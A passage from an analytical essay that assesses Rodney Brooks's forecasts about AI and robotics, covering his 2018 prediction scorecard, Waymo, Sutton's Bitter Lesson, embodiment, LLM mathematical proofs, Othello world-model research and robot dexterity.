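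Developers can supply part of the missing memory by having the model save notes to files and read them later. That may be enough for a long legal research project, which needs good records more than continuous experience. It seems less adequate for a companion that should learn from years with the same person. Brooks acknowledged that work on memory was under way. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also wants models that never stop learning, but in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls their tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones "totally curable". If he is right, the missing memory is an engineering problem and gives little reason to expect a long delay before AGI.

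### Technologies that run out

In a November essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks (2026) looked further back, to the history of steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. More than fifty years later, a more efficient design let them power factories, and by about 1838 they could carry ships across an ocean at a profit. The steam turbine of 1884 made large-scale electricity generation possible. But steam lost out to other engines in cars, and it never suited airplanes. Brooks dates the end of its run of successes to around 1900, though power stations still depend on it.

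He thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may reach their limits, as steam power did. He grants that they are having "tremendous success after success" and says nobody knows how far they can go or when they will stall. This view is much more cautious than his 2024 claim that LLMs cannot reason. It is a good reason to work on alternatives now, but a weak reason to expect AGI to be late. Steam transformed the world repeatedly for nearly two centuries before it reached its limits, and neural networks might lead to AGI before they reach theirs.

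It is also unclear what would count as running out. When Brooks published his forecasts in 2018, a commenter he addressed as Yann compared deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to thermal engines in general rather than to the steam engine. The gasoline engine replaced the steam engine in cars, but both turn heat into motion. Similarly, the successor to today's LLMs could be another kind of deep network. Brooks answered that he expected the hype around deep learning to burst but the techniques to remain.

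The other half of his 2026 argument is that new technologies take decades to become practical. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) traced the artificial neurons in today's networks to a design from 1960. Deep learning took over image recognition in 2012, and LLMs followed a decade later. If AGI needs an idea that is only now at the laboratory stage, this history suggests that AGI is a long way off.

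In all those cases, though, people did the research. jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, with AI systems designing ever better successors. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. If AI greatly speeds up research, the sixty years from the first such neurons to LLMs will be a poor guide to how long the next step takes.

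Brooks has a stronger case that new technology is adopted slowly. Engineers meant to replace the internet's old addressing system by about 2003, but in 2024 it still carried more than half of the traffic. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. AGI could therefore arrive well before it changes most workplaces.

### The forecasts of 2018

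On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. NET ("no earlier than") 2030 means something will not happen before 2030, and BY 2030 means it will happen by then. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Some forecasts have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

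The table lists Brooks's main AI predictions and his verdicts on them, up to the revision in Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Closed, with no comment in the 2025 or 2026 scorecard |
| The press and researchers move past the Turing test as a measure of progress | NET 2022 | Has happened |
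| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic, because the memory is missing |
| A robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right, called early in July 2026 |
| A deployed robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | NET 2028 | Right, called early in July 2026 |
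| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Brooks's most impressive hit is his forecast of a next big thing in AI beyond deep learning. He also predicted that researchers would already have published papers about it, and *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind LLMs, had appeared in June 2017. But LLMs are deep networks, and Brooks's own January 2026 scorecard describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers. The forecast holds up if it was about fashion, as he told Yann when he predicted a "new poster child" for AI, but it failed as a forecast that the field would move on to a different technology. The entry on press stories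 has a similar weakness, since a few articles would make it true however well deep learning was doing.

Brooks didn't at first recognize LLMs as the next big thing in AI. He later recalled thinking at the start of 2023 that it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quoted a new forecast from that same month, that LLMs "may find a niche" but their novelty would wear off. A year later, he scored his prediction of a next big thing as a success because of LLMs.

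### How much a NET forecast proves

A NET ("no earlier than") forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so it counts as right even if the event comes decades later or never. Brooks said in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he scored the forecast as correct, but admitted that it had probably been wildly optimistic. In July 2026 he closed seven forecasts early across his three subjects. He counted the six NET forecasts as right. The seventh, a BY forecast of weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, was wrong.

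These NET ("no earlier than") forecasts were still informative because prominent people were promising earlier dates, and Brooks was much closer to the truth than the industry was. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and by his count none had come true.

Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, is the hardest case to score. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Rather than accept it as a plain miss, he introduced a category that month called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he forecast but differ from what companies had promised.

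His main reason is that people help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light or go around a truck, other staff take calls from passengers, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests for confirmation that remote staff fell behind in answering them, and stopped cars blocked intersections. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and sometimes drops him half a block from home, so its pick-up and drop-off points are not fully arbitrary.

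By July 2026 Brooks was treating the 2032 entry as settled. He counted six dated car forecasts still open between 2031 and 2045, which is correct only if that entry is excluded. He also said he wanted to claim accuracy in cases like this. But in the same post he relaxed his standard for another entry, which said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services that use remote helpers, and he still expects to be right because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Under that standard, the 2032 forecast would be wrong if not for the complaint about pick-up points. Most people who booked a ride in an empty car in 2024 would probably say he was wrong by years.

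The tables also leave out some of his weakest forecasts, including his 2023 remark about LLMs finding a niche and his warning that there might be another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, "just around the corner". The Los Angeles Times quoted that warning in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Two years later, he wrote that the hype was at its peak and the investment massive.

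### What the record says about AGI

His newer forecast about LLMs will not settle the question of AGI either, because it sets no threshold for success and could come true with or without AGI. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks said that the key to good deployments up to 2036 would be LLMs that can explain which data led to which outputs. He also expected companies to compete over mechanisms for boxing LLMs in. In January 2026 he counted the links in Google Gemini's answers as early progress, but a link only shows a page that supports an answer and does not trace the answer to the model's training data.

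The 2018 forecasts closest to AGI are the three about a mouse, a dog and a six-year-old's understanding, and all three are still open. Brooks gave no test for any of them, and wrote that the mouse forecast would need a new blog post to explain. They fit his own idea of AGI as a being with a continuing life. A system could do every intellectual task a person can without fulfilling any of the three, so even if Brooks were right about all of them, that would be little evidence about AGI in the usual sense.

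Brooks came closer to a direct forecast in the text below the AI table, though he gave no date. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people do, and that progress would come as "point solutions for a long, long time". He put the field at less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and admitted that he had made the number up. His forecast has mostly held for robots, as his entries on elder care and delivery show. But it is hard to call language models point solutions when the same kind of model now translates between languages, writes working programs and proves theorems.

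## Whether the lessons of robotics apply to language models

One kind of model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, perhaps because general learning methods, given enough data and computing power, beat anything people design by hand. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) drew this conclusion from 70 years of AI research. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helped at first each time, but then held the field back until larger-scale search or learning produced a breakthrough.

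Brooks would have agreed with part of Sutton's argument in 1987. Sutton's claim that "building in how we think we think does not work" is close to Brooks's complaint that AI researchers had copied the reasoning people notice in themselves. But Brooks's alternative was also mostly designed by hand. He wired the first walking controller for Genghis one finite-state machine at a time. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990), Pattie Maes and Brooks had the robot learn to walk by coordinating its leg movements, but they programmed the individual movements themselves.

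Six days later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning moves the human work elsewhere instead of removing it. People still design the network, choose how to train it and prepare the data. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labeling images, whose designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He thought these networks needed more built-in knowledge. One had read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. He also wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including power. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

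Brooks is right that people still do much of the work. But Sutton's essay had allowed for convolution, so the two disagreed about how much knowledge to build in, and later evidence on that question favored Sutton. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, which has much less built-in knowledge of images. The transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and matched or beat them after training on 300 million. Brooks's point about the amount of data still holds, since no child needs 300 million pictures to learn to recognize objects.

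Sutton does not think LLMs are the answer, though. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In his 2019 essay, he had already called for agents that "can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. He is closer to Brooks on this than to many people who cite his essay in favor of bigger language models.

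### Does abstract reasoning need a body?

In his physical grounding hypothesis of 1990, Brooks ruled out typed input and output, and he expected reasoning to come fairly easily once a machine could move and sense. In late 2026, AI systems that work with typed symbols helped settle two of the most famous questions in mathematics.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge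 guided the search, and according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Two weeks later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. One counterexample refutes it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a Lean proof of one. In its papers, OpenAI extends the result to infinitely many counterexamples.

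People can reason about a four-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in five dimensions, though nobody has ever handled one, so reasoning about an object cannot require bodily experience of it. It might still depend on bodies indirectly. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical ideas out of bodily ones, such as the idea of a set out of experience with containers. AI models learned their mathematics from what people wrote. One of OpenAI's two proofs, for example, uses objects called lasagna modules, which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). If reasoning depends on bodies in this indirect way, text already carries human experience of the world, and a model can acquire it by reading.

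This reply may well be right, but it does not save the hypothesis, because a machine that can inherit its grounding does not need sensors of its own. Brooks has conceded much of this. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he wrote that LLMs had become proficient with language without the grounding that everyone had expected them to need, a change he called "head spinning" for most researchers, including himself.

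In 1990 Brooks claimed that bodily skills must come before reasoning and that they are harder to build. The proofs refute the first claim, at least for machines that can learn from human writing, but fit the second quite well. In July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof, Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary home, with its steps and clutter. But the order in which machines acquire abilities is weak evidence of how hard those abilities are to build, just as the order in which abilities evolved is. Mathematicians have been writing down their reasoning for centuries, and nobody has recorded human movement in nearly as much detail.

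LLMs can act as well as read. An agent working in Lean, for example, can submit a proof step, receive an error message and try something else. Like Etzioni's softbot, such an agent is arguably situated but not embodied, although its actions immediately change what it reads next. If so, the proofs show that a reasoner does not need a physical world to act in, but leave open whether it needs a world of some other kind.

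A system trained without human text would be a better test. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It had no body and studied no human games, but board games are closed worlds. If a system started from the axioms of mathematics in the same way and reached research-level results, it would show that even inherited experience is unnecessary. Brooks's view would gain support if training a model on robot experience improved its performance on unrelated abstract problems more than training it on the same amount of extra text.

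### Do useful representations arise by themselves?

In his 1987 paper, Brooks observed that neural network researchers seemed to hope that representations would arise spontaneously in their networks. He did not share this hope, because he thought representations were unnecessary and existed only in the mind of an observer.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small transformer on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players flip each other's discs to their own color. The model received only lists of moves, such as E3 or D6, and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. Memorization could not explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that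 began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the trained model still made only about two illegal predictions in 10,000 on those games.

The researchers then used probes, which are small separate networks that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. They were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the model had random weights.

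Li and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity until the probes read one disc as the opposite color, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the researchers checked its original predictions against the altered board. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. The model was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves. This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier one, which Brooks could have rejected because a probe is just the sort of observer he had in mind.

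Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the model represented the board more simply than Li's group had thought. It recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. This resembles Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me", the kind of representation Brooks preferred to named objects. He seems to have been right about the form useful representations can take and wrong to expect nothing from neural networks.

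Work from 2025 extended these findings to larger models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used some of the same internal features for the same idea in English, French and Chinese, which helps explain the skill at translation that Brooks called miraculous.

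Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) presented the best evidence on the other side in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on a planet. Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance from its sun cuts the force to a quarter. The model's outputs instead fitted a nonsensical formula that changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so the model had learned to continue orbits without learning the law that produces them.

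The same researchers retrained Othello models to output the whole board. When a model got the board wrong, its version often allowed the same next moves as the correct one. A model can contain information about the board and still fail to apply it to a new task, so this finding is consistent with Li's result. Toto's map had a similar limitation, since the robot could use it only to navigate.

Someone who expects scaling to work can reply that Vafa's models were small and trained on one narrow kind of data, so their training did little to favour representations more general than the task required. Reusable representations are more useful to an LLM that has to handle physics problems, programs and travel plans. A sceptic can answer that broad training may just produce a larger collection of shortcuts. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to find a representation inside a large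 model, set several unfamiliar tasks that depend on it, and check that altering it changes the model's answers in all of them. The Dallas experiment does part of this for a simple fact about geography.

Brooks now accepts that world models could be useful additions to LLMs and robots, but he doubts some of the ways people are trying to get them. In January 2026 he mocked plans to learn world models by having agents play video games. A game already contains a geometric model and a small physics engine, so he thought it would be cheaper to read the source code, or buy it. This objection is fair if the aim is to recover the game's own physics, but weaker if the game is only practice for learning about places that have no source code.

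### Will the same methods give robots skilled hands?

Brooks's September 2025 essay is his most detailed argument that the success of LLMs will not carry over to robots. Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, planned to train them largely on video of people doing chores. They hoped that enough video would teach robots to use their hands, as enough text had taught models to use language. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that humanoids would soon do manual work as well as people and more cheaply.

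Brooks argued that the earlier successes of machine learning all depended on people preparing the data in the right form. Speech recognition systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Researchers based the structure of image networks on studies of vision in cats and monkeys. LLMs receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and people invented writing to carry language across distance and time. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch, sending it somewhere else and playing it back.

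The LLM example is the weakest of the three, because a program picks the tokens from statistics. Sutton could also point to image transformers, which work with less built-in structure. But no learning method can recover information that its data does not contain, and Brooks's evidence on touch suggests that video leaves out a great deal. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

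Some robot builders have a person operate the robot remotely while it records the movements. Brooks quoted his colleague Benjie Holson, who said the operator usually feels no force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and works to a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimeters. Folding a towel is possible under those conditions, which may be why demonstrations feature it so often. Brooks thought a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT was a step in the right direction. A robot hand with touch sensors sits about 10 centimeters from the wearer's hand and copies its movements, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

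Brooks also believes that robots are learning the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next action. He suspects that people follow a plan when they handle objects and adjust it by touch, and he suggested that a finite state machine might represent such a plan. This approach is closer to the sequencer that Gat and others put on top of Brooks's reactive layers than to the direct links from sensing to action in Herbert's arm.

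A reader of the essay objected that sceptics had once said the same about language, and that LLMs had succeeded despite seeming to lack the right data. The two cases differ because an LLM trains on text and produces text, so its data contains complete examples of what it has to produce. A robot that trains on video has to produce forces, which the video does not record. It could perhaps infer some of them from how objects bend and slip, or learn them by trial and error on its own hardware. Another reader suggested replacing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks answered that he did not object to such solutions and was criticising the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone. This makes his claim easier to defend, but it also means that a skilled robot with a few extra sensors would not refute it.

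In January 2026 Brooks repeated his prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he said it might improve markedly. He set no test for "pathetic". His 2018 forecast put general availability of dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040, so if both forecasts are right, most of the improvement has to come between 2036 and 2040. Brooks has a commercial interest in the matter because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why it bothers.

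The progress Brooks reports came from a simpler kind of hand. In the same review, he wrote that suction grippers had become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles over the previous eight years, while hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly and learning methods had not sped up that improvement. A suction cup bends to fit the object and the vacuum holds it, so the robot has little need to sense or control force. Brooks allowed that purely visual data might be enough to train such a gripper, which fits his view that the video leaves out touch.

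He was harsher about humanoids. He complained that their makers' videos usually showed a slow pinch grasp, and that in live demonstrations a person was operating the robot remotely. None of the videos showed a robot grasping something it could not see, as a person does when reaching into a bag for keys. This is a competitor's account, but some of the makers were cautious too. Brooks quoted a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which several founders played down the hype at an industry event.

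Holson has proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, and they would make a good test. They include hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. If a robot that had learned from video alone could do most of them with objects it had never handled, Brooks would be wrong about the data. If robots could do this only after engineers gave them a good sense of touch, he would be right about the data but could still be wrong in his prediction for 2036.
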